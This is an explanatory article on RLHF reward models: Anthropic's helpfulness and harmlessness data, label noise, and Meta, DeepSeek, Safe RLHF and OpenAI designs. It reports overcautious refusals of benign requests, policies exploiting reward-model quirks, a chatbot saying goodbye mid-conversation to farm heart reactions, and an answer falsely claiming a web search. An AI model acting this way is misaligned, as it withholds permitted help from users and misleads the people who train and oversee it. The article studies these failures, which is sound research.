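People also disagreed about what counted as harm. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate how far the worker in each of 1,000 conversations had succeeded in making the assistant say something bad. Agreement among the reviewers and that worker was 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to yes or no. These ratings covered whole conversations rather than single choices, so they do not directly measure errors in the comparisons, but a reward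 model trained on such judgements learns a standard on which the raters only partly agree.

### Three batches and seven model sizes

Anthropic collected the comparisons in three batches, using better models each time.

| Batch | Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A language model trained to act as if it had been given examples of good assistant behaviour | 44,000 | 42,000 |
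| Best-of-n | The same model, with a reward model selecting replies, usually from 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | Policies trained with reinforcement learning and updated about once a week | 22,000 | None |

The harmlessness data therefore came almost entirely from the first and weakest model. The helpfulness data included replies from much better ones.

The team trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times as large as the one before. After a preliminary stage of training on ranked posts from the web, each model made a single pass through the workers' comparisons. For helpfulness, Bai and colleagues found that accuracy roughly followed this formula:

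accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 100 billion) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of comparisons. By this formula, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 80,000 comparisons would predict the worker's choice 72% of the time. Doubling the data would raise accuracy about twice as much as doubling the size of the model. For OpenAI's summaries, model size mattered more than data. When Anthropic trained its own reward models on OpenAI's summary comparisons, accuracy did not follow any simple formula. The best balance between data and model size on one task therefore may not hold for another.

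### Whether the scores meant what they implied

A reward model is well calibrated if people pick the higher-scoring reply as often as the gap between the two scores implies, for example in about 73% of pairs that are one point apart. Reward models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated. Those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident: they were right a little more often than their scores implied.

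If the scores are well calibrated and reinforcement learning raises the policy's average score by one point, people should prefer its new replies to its old ones about 73% of the time, which is a lead of 174 points on the Elo scale.

This holds only for the range of scores the team tested, and the reward models were less accurate when both replies scored highly. Bai and colleagues explain that good replies are harder to tell apart, that the training data contained fewer of them, and that two high-scoring replies usually have similar scores. Reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards these high scores, where the reward model is least reliable.

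### The election answer

The team also wanted a test that did not depend on its workers' choices, so it used a set of comparisons that Anthropic had written earlier to cover helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The best reward model picked the intended reply 86% of the time. Researchers at Google had reported an average of 75% for people on the same test. Because Anthropic had chosen the intended replies, the result shows that the reward model agreed with Anthropic more often than the average person did, but not necessarily that it had better judgement.

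The reward model was confidently wrong on three of the comparisons, and all three were failures of honesty. In the worst, a user asks how US presidential elections work. In one reply, the assistant admits it doesn't know and suggests a Google search. In the other, which the reward model strongly preferred, the assistant claims to have done the search and explains the Electoral College fluently but gets several facts wrong. It says there are 270 electors and that a candidate needs 250 votes to win, when the real figures are 538 and 270.

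Bai and colleagues think the unfamiliar style of the replies may explain the mistake, because people had written both of them and the reward model had trained only on text from language models. The workers' habits probably also contributed. The team had not expected them to check facts much, and a worker who does not look up the number of electors will usually prefer the fuller answer.

Anthropic also hired professional writers to produce examples of good replies, but workers preferred its best policy's replies about 57% of the time. The policy's reply about the origin of the word "gaol" contained mistakes that most readers would have missed without a reference book. Bai and colleagues conclude that human feedback stops penalising errors once they become subtle enough, and that other methods may be better for training honesty.

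The reward models did better on harm. Researchers elsewhere had published conversations in which people tried to provoke chatbots, with the harmful replies labeled. The reward models scored these replies clearly lower, although the chatbots probably wrote quite differently from Anthropic's models.

### How the policies became evasive

Earlier in the project, many of the policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they were likely to recommend therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure.

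Bai and colleagues trace this to how they collected the harmlessness data. Suppose a worker asks how to steal from a shop, and one reply explains a method while the other says "I can't answer that." The worker picks the first reply as more harmful, so the reward model reasonably learns that the refusal is better. A better reply might explain why stealing is a bad idea and ask whether the person is short of money, but if neither reply does this, the comparison cannot teach the reward model to prefer it to a refusal.

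Later turns made the problem worse. The conversation continued from the more harmful reply, so the next comparison began after the assistant had explained how to steal. After the first turn, the data contained almost no examples of an assistant handling a harmful request well, so the reward model learned what the policy should avoid but very little about what it should do instead.

Refusing is also easy to learn, because the policy only has to recognise that a request is harmful. The policy's harmlessness scores soon reached the top of the range in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores stayed in the usual range. Bai and colleagues describe this as over-optimising harmlessness while under-optimising helpfulness.

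The team partly fixed the problem by including more helpfulness prompts in the reinforcement learning, but traces of it remained in the final policy. When asked "How do we get rid of homeless people?", the policy replied that it did not understand the question. LaMDA, a Google chatbot, had answered the same question by talking about bad luck and mental illness.

Bai and colleagues recommended that workers in future work choose the *best* reply to a harmful request. They hoped to train a "hostage negotiator", an assistant that would explain its objection and perhaps talk the person out of the plan. They still expected some tension between helpfulness and harmlessness. Reward models trained only on comparisons for one did much worse than chance on comparisons for the other.

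Evasive replies can also make an assistant look better on a safety test than it should. Ganguli and colleagues compared several types of assistant and found that the hardest to provoke was one that generated 16 replies and showed workers the two that the reward model rated least harmful. It tended to stay harmless by being evasive, but a developer who counted only successful attacks would have ranked it first.

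### Splitting the data to look for over-optimisation

Bai and colleagues looked for over-optimisation without collecting new human judgements. They split the comparisons from the first two batches in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained a policy against one reward model and scored the policy's replies with both.

Both scores should rise together if the policy's replies are improving, but if the policy is exploiting quirks of the reward model it trains against, that model's score should rise faster. With 52-billion-parameter models, the two scores stayed close for about the first 150,000 training samples, then separated, with the reward model used for training giving the higher score. Larger reward models were harder to exploit. Policies trained against small ones eventually scored poorly under a large one.

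The test can only find errors that the two reward models do not share. Both learned from the same workers, so if those workers rewarded fluent but inaccurate answers, both models probably did too. A reply like the election answer could raise both scores, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a judgement by people who check the facts.

For much of training in the same runs, the reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. Bai and colleagues suggest that this is because a small policy change of size s raises the reward in proportion to s, but the KL divergence in proportion to s². The reward should then follow the square root of the divergence while the changes stay small. Gao's team later used the same square root in its curves for over-optimisation.

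Anthropic used a very weak KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, while Stiennon and colleagues had used 0.05. The divergence usually stayed below 100, so the penalty took less than 0.1 points off the reward. The team thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

### New comparisons every week

To collect more comparisons of high-scoring replies, Anthropic trained the best policy it could and had workers chat with it and compare its replies. It then added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained new reward models and policies from scratch, and repeated the process roughly weekly for about five weeks.

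Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's replies less varied, which would have made the new data less varied too. To limit this, the team gave workers several versions of the policy at once.

The new replies scored higher, and they were harder to judge. The final reward model predicted workers' choices 74% of the time on the base batch, 70% on the best-of-n batch and 67% on the online batch.

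Workers clearly preferred the policies from weekly training to the earlier ones, but the newer policies also had about 20% more data and better training settings. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment on helpfulness alone. They trained two policies with identical settings, one using about 44,000 comparisons from the base batch and the other using the same number drawn equally from all three batches. Workers clearly preferred the second policy. This is good evidence that newer comparisons improve a policy more than the same number of old ones. However, the new batches drew on both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

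Even with weekly retraining, the reward model predicted much larger improvements than workers saw. Much of the gap arose because the policy was trained to write one reply at the end of a conversation that other models had produced. With workers, the policy or a rival model wrote every reply, so the conversations went in different directions. The reward model's predictions were considerably closer to workers' preferences when it scored the conversations with workers.

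Adding up score differences may also have exaggerated the improvement. If version C of a policy scores two points higher than B, and B scores two points higher than A, each newer version should beat the one before it about 88% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model then implies that C beats A 98% of the time, but Bai and colleagues expected the true figure to be lower.

### What later audits found

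Anthropic publicly released its comparisons as a dataset that researchers usually call HH-RLHF. It has 160,800 training pairs and 8,552 test pairs. Other teams have since examined it in far more detail than Anthropic did at the time.

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 of the replies that the dataset labels as the more harmless of a pair. They judged only 11.8% acceptable, meaning that the assistant refused for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model failed to answer, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and workers had chosen them only because the other reply was worse.

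A "better" label on a harmful reply can be correct. If both replies help a thief, the less useful one is still less harmful, and a reward model can learn from the difference. Harmful replies labelled "better" are a greater problem for anyone who trains a policy to imitate the preferred replies. The large share of failed answers also adds to Anthropic's own account of evasiveness. Workers had often chosen between a harmful answer and a useless one, and those choices would tend to train the reward model to score confused answers highly.

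To see what models learn from the data, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small language models on it using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. They then gave the models unsafe requests and safe requests that sound unsafe. After training on the helpfulness data alone, GPT-2 Large refused about 0.1% of each kind. After training on the full dataset, it refused 61% of the unsafe requests and 34% of the safe ones. The other two models showed the same pattern. The researchers counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so some of the replies they counted were probably confused rather than cautious.

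The trained GPT-2 refused 92% of safe questions that mentioned African Americans and 20% of those that mentioned older people. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmlessness data, while "old" and "young" appear more often in the helpfulness data. When the researchers removed every conversation whose prompt contained one of 50 such terms, GPT-2's refusals of safe requests fell from 34% to 23%, but its refusals of unsafe requests also fell, from 61% to 49%.

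*Elephant in the Room* (2024) presents a cleaned version of the dataset. Its filter removed 1,023 of 2,307 harmlessness pairs in one subset, 903 of them as toxic, but only 96 of 2,341 helpfulness pairs. In one toxic example, the preferred reply tells the user "I think you need to get a new mom." But the filter removed less than 5% of a much larger training set, so estimates of how common bad replies are depend heavily on the method and the sample.

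### Wrong labels and honest disagreement

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels are wrong, which is close to the 37% of comparisons on which Anthropic's researchers and workers disagreed. Unless the 39% estimate is too high, many of these labels must follow some pattern that a model can learn, such as a shared taste for longer or more confident replies. If they were all random mistakes, even a perfect reward model could match only 61% of the held-out labels, and Anthropic's matched between 67% and 74%.

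In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), researchers reversed some of the labels in several datasets. Reward models trained on HH-RLHF lost confidence sooner than those trained on most of the others, which suggests that its original labels were noisier. The dataset also contains more pairs of very similar replies. Noise and similarity are hard to separate because people disagree more about which reply is better when the two are similar.

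Removing doubtful comparisons can help or hurt, depending on how developers identify them. Stiennon's team had found that discarding doubtful summary labels usually made its reward model worse. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) used a group of reward models to estimate how strongly each HH-RLHF label was supported. The 20% of comparisons with the weakest support significantly reduced a reward model's accuracy. Reversing the labels that appeared to be wrong improved accuracy, so even those pairs contained useful information. But a reward model trained only on the comparisons with the strongest support quickly fitted them almost perfectly by learning superficial patterns.

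The most detailed recent audit is Google's *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026), which looked for labels that conflicted with those of similar conversations. For each comparison, the researchers measured how likely a language model was to predict the human label, with and without first seeing a similar labeled comparison. They flagged the comparisons where this likelihood changed a lot, and another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, decided which of those labels were wrong. It confirmed errors in the flagged comparisons about 2.2 times as often as in comparisons picked at random.

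After Song and colleagues trained a policy with DPO, it favoured the labelled reply in only 41% of the training pairs with confirmed labelling errors, compared with 71% of clean pairs. The test set also had errors. On the test labels that Gemini marked as wrong, models trained on the data disagreed with the human label 73% to 83% of the time, so they lost benchmark points for judgements that were probably correct.

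Correcting or removing the suspicious training pairs raised accuracy by only 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points overall, but by 3.1 to 3.5 points on the test pairs whose labels the researchers had corrected. Either the remaining noise is hard to find or most of it has little effect on accuracy. The researchers used a language model to decide which labels were errors, and its judgments of what is harmful may differ from the workers' without being better.

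### Who still uses the data

HH-RLHF has outlasted the models that Anthropic built with it. Chehbouni and colleagues found that by late 2024, more than 1,000 papers had cited Anthropic's work and developers had trained more than 200 public models on the data. They examined 100 of the most prominent citing papers, and fewer than half were about safety. Most used the dataset as a benchmark for training methods or cited the work as background. About half mentioned a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, often as an unavoidable consequence of making models safe. Bai and colleagues had attributed part of the trade-off to the way they collected their data.

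Researchers continued to use the data in 2025 and 2026, increasingly to study how to learn from unreliable labels. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), for example, sorted the comparisons by how easily a reward model could fit them, and found that reward models trained on the easier half learned faster and generalised better. These studies don't show that any company still trains a commercial chatbot on the data. Its well-documented flaws are now part of its value to researchers, but a higher score on its test set is weak evidence that a reward model judges harm better.

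## Choosing between one combined score and separate scores

Anthropic collected its helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons separately, then trained one reward model on both. A developer can instead train a reward model for each quality and combine their scores during reinforcement learning. Either way, the policy trains on a single number, so helpfulness has to be weighed against harmlessness. A combined reward model learns that balance from its training data, while a developer who uses separate models has to write a rule for combining the scores.

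### Why a scorer trained on one quality fails on the other

Suppose one user asks how to get into a neighbour's flat while she is away, and another asks how to get into their own flat after losing the key. Each request gets two replies, instructions and a refusal. Judges asked which reply is more helpful will pick the instructions both times, so a reward model trained only on their choices learns to score instructions higher. Harmlessness comparisons come mostly from people trying to provoke bad behaviour, so a reward model trained only on those learns to favour refusals.

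Each lesson is right for only one of the two requests. A reward model trained only on helpfulness would pick the burglary instructions nearly every time, so its accuracy on harmful requests could be close to zero, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

Experiments show the same pattern. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained small reward models on Anthropic's public comparisons. The models trained only on harmlessness ranked the replies correctly in 98.7% of test pairs where the assistant should refuse, but in just 5.8% of pairs where the request only sounded dangerous and the assistant should answer.

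### Anthropic's mixing experiments

Bai and colleagues trained reward models on mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, ranging from all of one to all of the other in steps of ten percentage points. Every mixture had 42,000 comparisons, so differences in the amount of data could not explain the results. Models trained on only one kind of comparison had accuracy far below chance on the other. Those trained on a mix learned both, and the larger ones were much less sensitive to the exact proportions.

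The team also kept the data fixed and changed how much each kind of error counted:

total loss = helpfulness loss + λ · harmlessness loss

With λ at 10, a mistake on a harmlessness comparison counts ten times as much as one on a helpfulness comparison. Anthropic had fewer harmlessness comparisons, so a weight above 1 was a natural way to compensate. Raising λ from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest model (13 million parameters) but by only 1.5% in the largest (52 billion).

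Bai and colleagues suggest that a combined reward model may in effect first classify the request as reasonable or harmful, then score the reply by the standard that applies. Larger models would be better at the classification. Another experiment in the paper makes this plausible. The team measured how far a request's activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes text) lay from those of ordinary requests for help. In the largest model, a random harmful request lay further away than a random ordinary one about 85% of the time, even though the method used no harmful examples. With ten harmful examples, the figure rose to 94%. A large model therefore contains the information needed to tell the two kinds of request apart, but the experiment does not prove that the reward model uses it.

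These results reasonably support training one large reward model on both kinds of data. The developer then needs no rule for combining scores, and the exact mix of data matters little.

However, the tests were easier than real use. Each test comparison came from one of the two collections, whose requests look very different, such as planning a robbery and editing a letter. High accuracy on both collections shows that a reward model can apply the right standard when the request makes it obvious. It is weaker evidence of how the model handles requests to which both standards apply, such as a question about how much of a medicine is dangerous. Anthropic's workers judged either helpfulness or harmlessness, never how much of one to give up for the other, so a reward model can't learn from their choices how to balance the two.

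### Llama 2's two reward models

Meta used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety in its Llama 2 chatbots. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, argue that two models make the job easier because a single one would have to recognise hostile prompts as well as rank replies. Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons, giving annotators separate instructions for helpfulness and safety. For safety, annotators also recorded whether each reply was safe, and they judged both replies unsafe in 35% of the comparisons.

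Meta trained each reward model on both helpfulness and safety data. The helpfulness model used all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons plus an equal amount of other data, drawn from Meta's safety comparisons and public datasets. The safety model used 90% safety and harmlessness data and 10% helpfulness data. The helpfulness data particularly improved the safety model's accuracy on pairs in which both replies were safe.

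The table shows how often each reward model agreed with Meta's annotators.

| Test comparisons | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, all pairs | 63.2% | 56.2% |
| Safety, all pairs | 62.8% | 64.5% |
| Helpfulness, one reply "significantly better" | 80.7% | 64.6% |
| Safety, one reply "significantly better" | 89.9% | 94.3% |

Each model did best on its own quality, but the safety model was seven points behind on helpfulness, while the helpfulness model was less than two points behind on safety. The helpfulness model had also trained on safety data, so it was already close to a combined model, and its results suggest that combining the two lowers accuracy only slightly on average. The better argument for a separate safety model is that it made fewer mistakes on clear-cut safety pairs, where a developer would most want to avoid them. Its error rate on those pairs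 was 5.7%, compared with 10.1% for the helpfulness model (last row).

Meta combined the two scores, which run from 0 to 1, with this rule:

reward = safety score, if the prompt is tagged as risky or the safety score is below 0.15

reward = helpfulness score, otherwise

Meta had tagged the prompts that might draw unsafe replies. The low threshold covers prompts that nobody had tagged. Three invented examples show how the rule works:

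| Request and reply | Tagged? | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bread recipe, with clear steps | No | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Getting into a neighbour's flat, with instructions | Yes | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| A joke for a leaving card, mocking the colleague's religion | No | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The recipe gets its helpfulness score. The burglary instructions get their safety score, 0.20, because of the tag, even though that score is above the threshold. The joke gets its safety score, 0.05, because that score is below the threshold.

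Before training, Meta converted these rewards with the logit function, ln(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out values near 0 and 1. The recipe's 0.80 becomes 1.39, and the joke's 0.05 becomes −2.94. Meta then rescaled the results to make training more stable and balance the reward against the KL penalty.

On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the replies that scored below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, but the threshold missed 45% of all unsafe replies. Had the joke scored 0.25 for safety, the rule would have given it a reward of 0.70. The tags have the opposite drawback, because the rule ignores the helpfulness score on tagged prompts. A curt refusal and a thoughtful reply that offers a lawful alternative therefore earn the same reward if their safety scores are equal.

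### DeepSeek-R1's separate training data

The Chinese company DeepSeek also used two reward models for R1, its 2025 reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before a final answer. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of replies. An earlier DeepSeek model judged each pair four times, with the replies in random order, and the team kept only pairs with a clear average preference. The team also kept the preferred and rejected replies similar in length overall, so that the reward model would not learn to favour long ones.

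The safety model was trained on replies to 106,000 prompts, with each reply labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines. It learned to classify single replies rather than compare pairs. Classification suits qualities with a minimum standard, such as safety, because a comparison only identifies the less harmful of two replies, and both may be dangerous.

Separate models also let DeepSeek score different parts of the output. The helpfulness model scored only the final answer, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The safety model scored the reasoning as well, since harmful content could appear there.

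DeepSeek assigned each general request to either the helpfulness or the safety dataset, and the matching reward model scored the reply. The published rule has no equivalent of Meta's threshold, so an unsafe reply to a request in the helpfulness dataset would get no safety penalty. DeepSeek used these learned scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final training stage, alongside rule-based rewards for subjects such as mathematics. It had found that training against the learned scores for longer could lead the policy to exploit their flaws.

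### Safe RLHF and a limit on harm

Another approach aims to keep harm below a limit. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had workers check each reply against 14 categories of harm and label it safe or unsafe. The workers then ranked the replies to each prompt separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness.

Asking workers about helpfulness and safety separately made their judgements more consistent. They agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. In quality checks, researchers approved at least 90% of the separate judgements but fewer than 80% of the overall ones. This advantage comes from asking two questions, so a developer could keep it while training one reward model on the answers.

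The team trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a "cost model" on the harmlessness rankings, which gives more harmful replies higher costs. A limit on cost requires a meaningful zero, which comparisons alone cannot provide, so the team added the safe and unsafe labels to the cost model's loss. The extra terms push the costs of unsafe replies above zero and those of safe replies below it, as if each reply had been compared with an imaginary one on the boundary between safe and unsafe.

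Ideally, every reply would have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so Dai and colleagues limited the average instead:

maximise the average of R(x, y), subject to: average of C(x, y) + d ≤ 0

R is the helpfulness reward and C is the cost. The developer chooses d, which sets the limit on average cost, and a larger d means a lower limit. The algorithm trains the policy on R − λC and adjusts λ during training. λ rises when the average cost is above the limit, so that harm counts for more, and falls when the average cost is well below it.

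Suppose the burglary instructions have a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, while a refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −2. With λ at 0.5, the instructions score 1.5 and the refusal scores 1.0, so training favours the instructions. If too many replies like this push the average cost over the limit, λ rises. When λ reaches 3, the instructions score −1 and the refusal scores 6.

Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, a small open chatbot. On their evaluation prompts, the share of harmful replies fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. Human judges also rated the final model 364 Elo points more helpful, so it had not become safe merely by refusing everything. Alpaca started with little safety training, which left plenty of room for improvement, and the team wrote or selected the evaluation prompts itself.

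The team also used GPT-4 to compare the method with seven fixed values of λ, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high values improved one quality but worsened the other. Values of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of the adjustable version. In theory, a perfect optimiser could reach the same policy with some fixed value of λ. In practice, the adjustable version saves the developer from finding that value by trial and error, and λ can change as the policy does.

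A limit on the average cost can still allow harmful replies. Three replies with costs of −3, −3 and 4 have an average cost below zero, even though the third is harmful. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model will meet even the average limit, and proposes a version with a probabilistic guarantee. Any such guarantee applies only to the cost model's scores, so it cannot cover harm that the cost model fails to detect.

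### The problem of hidden context

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) make a more general argument against combining the data. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judge's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. When a developer mixes helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, the question each judge was answering becomes hidden context.

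A reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss provably ranks responses by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. A response's Borda count is its average chance of being preferred to another response, across all judges. The proof assumes that data is unlimited and that every pair of responses is equally likely to be compared.

The burglary request could get three replies: full instructions, vague tips or a refusal. Judges of helpfulness prefer them in that order, and judges of harmlessness prefer them in the reverse order. If 60% of the comparisons are about helpfulness, the full instructions beat each of the other replies 60% of the time. The vague tips win 50% of their comparisons on average and the refusal wins 40%, so the reward model ranks the full instructions first. The ranking would be the same for a request for help with a murder, because it depends on how many judges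 preferred each reply, not on how much harm the reply could do.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the same point with a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. Leaving out the grants saves the majority a little time and could greatly harm the minority, but each user's choice between two responses counts equally. They also proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from such comparisons, no matter how many there are.

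If disagreement among judges affects every response in roughly the same way, as ordinary carelessness might, ranking by Borda count gives the same order as ranking by average benefit. Mixing two opposed questions causes trouble because judges then disagree mostly about the replies where the balance between the two matters most.

The reply to this argument, suggested by Bai and colleagues, is that a large enough reward model can infer which question applies. In Anthropic's data, requests for help with burglary come almost entirely from workers who were judging harm. If the model can tell from the request which question applies, the context is no longer hidden, and the 60% in the example falls to nearly zero.

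Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful replies. They trained reward models on Anthropic's data and counted how often each scored the harmful reply above a safe one. They also measured the models' accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons.

| Training data | Preferred the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
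| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model inferred the right standard most of the time, but for a quarter of the jailbreaks it preferred the harmful reply. Jailbreaks often disguise a harmful request as an ordinary one, so they are a hard test for a model that must infer the standard from the request. The result supports both sides to some extent, because the model can infer the standard for typical requests, but an attacker can look for requests on which it fails.

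The researchers' remedy keeps a single model but has it predict a range of possible scores for each reply. A reply that some judges would love and others would hate gets a wide range. If training then uses a value near the bottom of the range, replies that are helpful but harmful lose their advantage. The best version reduced the preference for harmful replies to 13.4%, with 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness. Because the method needs no record of which question each judge answered, it is useful when judges have interpreted the same instructions differently. Where the developer has that record, as Anthropic did, a separate harmlessness score can work much better against jailbreaks. The harmlessness-only model preferred harmful replies 3.7% of the time.

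### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In the most direct recent test of combined training, Tanwar and Atanasova trained 54 reward models on helpfulness data, harmlessness data or both, and tested them on standard benchmarks. On some simple tests, the combined models did no worse than the specialised ones. On the easy part of AlpacaEval, a benchmark of chat replies, they picked the better reply 88.4% of the time, compared with 87.4% for the helpfulness-only models. On the easy part of MT-Bench, another benchmark, they scored 72.0% compared with 79.2%. On many other tests, they did worse than the better of the two specialised models. They also gave scores closer to zero, which would weaken the training signal.

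The researchers found that nearly half of the neurons most associated with one quality were also associated with the other. Copying the activity of these shared neurons from a specialised model into a combined one moved the combined model's scores towards the specialised model's preferences. The two qualities therefore seem to compete for the same parts of the network.

One of the paper's measures makes the losses look worse than they are. Of the test pairs that at least one specialised model ranked correctly, the combined models got 57% right on helpfulness tests and 62% on harmlessness tests. Two specialised models with opposite biases, one always favouring answers and the other always favouring refusals, will between them get nearly every pair right, which no single model could match. All 54 models came from two families of small language models, SmolLM2 and GPT-2, and Bai and colleagues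 had already found that small models handle the mixture worst. The experiment therefore explains how the conflict arises but cannot show whether it persists in much larger models.

Differences between reward models can become more serious once a policy trains against them. *Pragma-VL* (2026) compared three designs for scoring replies to prompts that include images, all built on the same seven-billion-parameter model. The design with a single output score led the policy to give the same stock refusal to harmful and legitimate requests. The paper's own design avoided this by using parallel outputs for the different qualities. This is a useful compromise because the scores share one network, but the developer can still see and weight them separately. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) likewise recommends separate rewards for harmful and harmless prompts, based on experiments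 with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

OpenAI's use of separate scores also addresses curt refusals. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), one score measures safety and the other helpfulness, and a reply must score well on both to earn a high reward. A truly unsafe reply earns nothing, however helpful it is. The helpfulness score also rewards indirect help, such as a safe alternative to what the user asked for. A reply that suggests phoning the neighbour can therefore earn more than "I can't help with that", a distinction absent from Meta's rule. Much of this benefit comes from a better definition of helpfulness, which a developer could also give to judges whose choices train a single reward model.

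Separate scores also make it easier to add a new aim and measure how much it lowers the other scores. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) added a third reward model to Meta's helpfulness and safety models to predict whether users would react to a reply with a heart. They kept the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and varied the new one. At a weight of 0.1, heart reactions in a live test rose by 9.7% and the helpfulness score fell by 4%. At 0.3, heart reactions rose by 28%, helpfulness fell by 16%, and the chatbot began to say goodbye in the middle of conversations, because users often react to a farewell with a heart.

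The new reward model also penalised proper refusals, since people rarely respond to a refusal with a heart. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the team relied on the safety model to counteract the bias. The bias would have been harder to notice and correct in a single combined model. The experiment also shows that separate scores require someone to choose how much each one counts and to keep checking the results. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) tries to reduce that work by balancing reward against harm while the model generates text, without changing the model's weights.

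A single reward model can also take the standard for judging replies as part of its input. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) describes one that reads the safety guidelines along with the request and the reply, so the context that Siththaranjan and colleagues worried about is no longer hidden. It was the most accurate of the models tested at ranking replies by how seriously they broke the guidelines. Two of the three test sets built pairs the same way as its training data, so the results are stronger evidence that the model learned the intended ranking than that it would handle different kinds of guidelines well.

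The evidence favours a separate score for harm. Serious mistakes do a lot of damage, attackers search for them, and a developer may need to change the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness without collecting new comparisons. The case for separate scores is much weaker when the qualities do not conflict. When Bai and colleagues trained large reward models on both OpenAI's summary comparisons and their own dialogue data, the models performed as well on each task as models trained on that task alone.

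## Why developers widened what one reward model judges

OpenAI's 2020 reward model for summaries learned only from Reddit posts. Two years later, OpenAI and Anthropic were both training reward models on requests for stories, advice, explanations and most other things a person might type. They said at the time that they did this mainly because their assistants had to handle all these requests and because collecting new human comparisons for each type cost too much. Anthropic added that a reward model could learn a new skill without getting worse at the old ones. Another argument is that narrow reward models misjudge unfamiliar material, but this is mostly inferred from results that developers published for other purposes.

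### What customers asked for

Most of the prompts for InstructGPT's reward model came from customers trying out earlier versions of InstructGPT on OpenAI's website. Contractors sorted them into ten categories, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* gives the share of each. The table shows the six largest, with examples adapted from the paper.

| Kind of request | Share | Example |
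|---|---|---|
| Generation | 45.6% | Write a story about a bear's trip to the beach |
| Open question answering | 12.4% | Name the capital of California |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% | Suggest ways to feel keen on a career again |
| Chat | 8.4% | Reply to someone who is feeling down |
| Rewriting | 6.6% | Turn a play's summary into an outline for an advert |
| Summarisation | 4.2% | Explain a passage to a second grader |

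Summarization, the only task in the 2020 project, made up about 4% of requests. OpenAI wanted InstructGPT to follow a wide range of written instructions, so it needed a reward model that covered them.

It also found that training on the wrong mix of tasks made a model's answers worse. OpenAI fine-tuned copies of GPT-3 (the model from which it built InstructGPT) on FLAN and T0, two large public collections of language tasks assembled by researchers elsewhere. Labellers compared their answers with those of a copy trained on answers written by OpenAI's contractors. The FLAN model won only 30% of these comparisons, and the T0 model won 27%. OpenAI's explanation is that public collections favour tasks that a program can easily mark, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%. All three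 models learned by imitation, so the result supports using a broad mix of prompts but does not test reward models.

OpenAI could have handled a broad mix of prompts by training a separate reward model for each of the ten categories and sending each response to the matching one. The InstructGPT paper doesn't compare this design with a single reward model, so the case for a single model is an inference.

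There are practical reasons for having one reward model judge many kinds of request. Some requests belong to several categories. Explaining a passage to a second grader counts as summarisation, but a model trained on summaries for adults might penalise the simple wording the child needs. Some categories are also small. Only 1.9% of customers' requests were to extract information from a text, or about 500 of the 26,584 customer prompts used to train the reward model.

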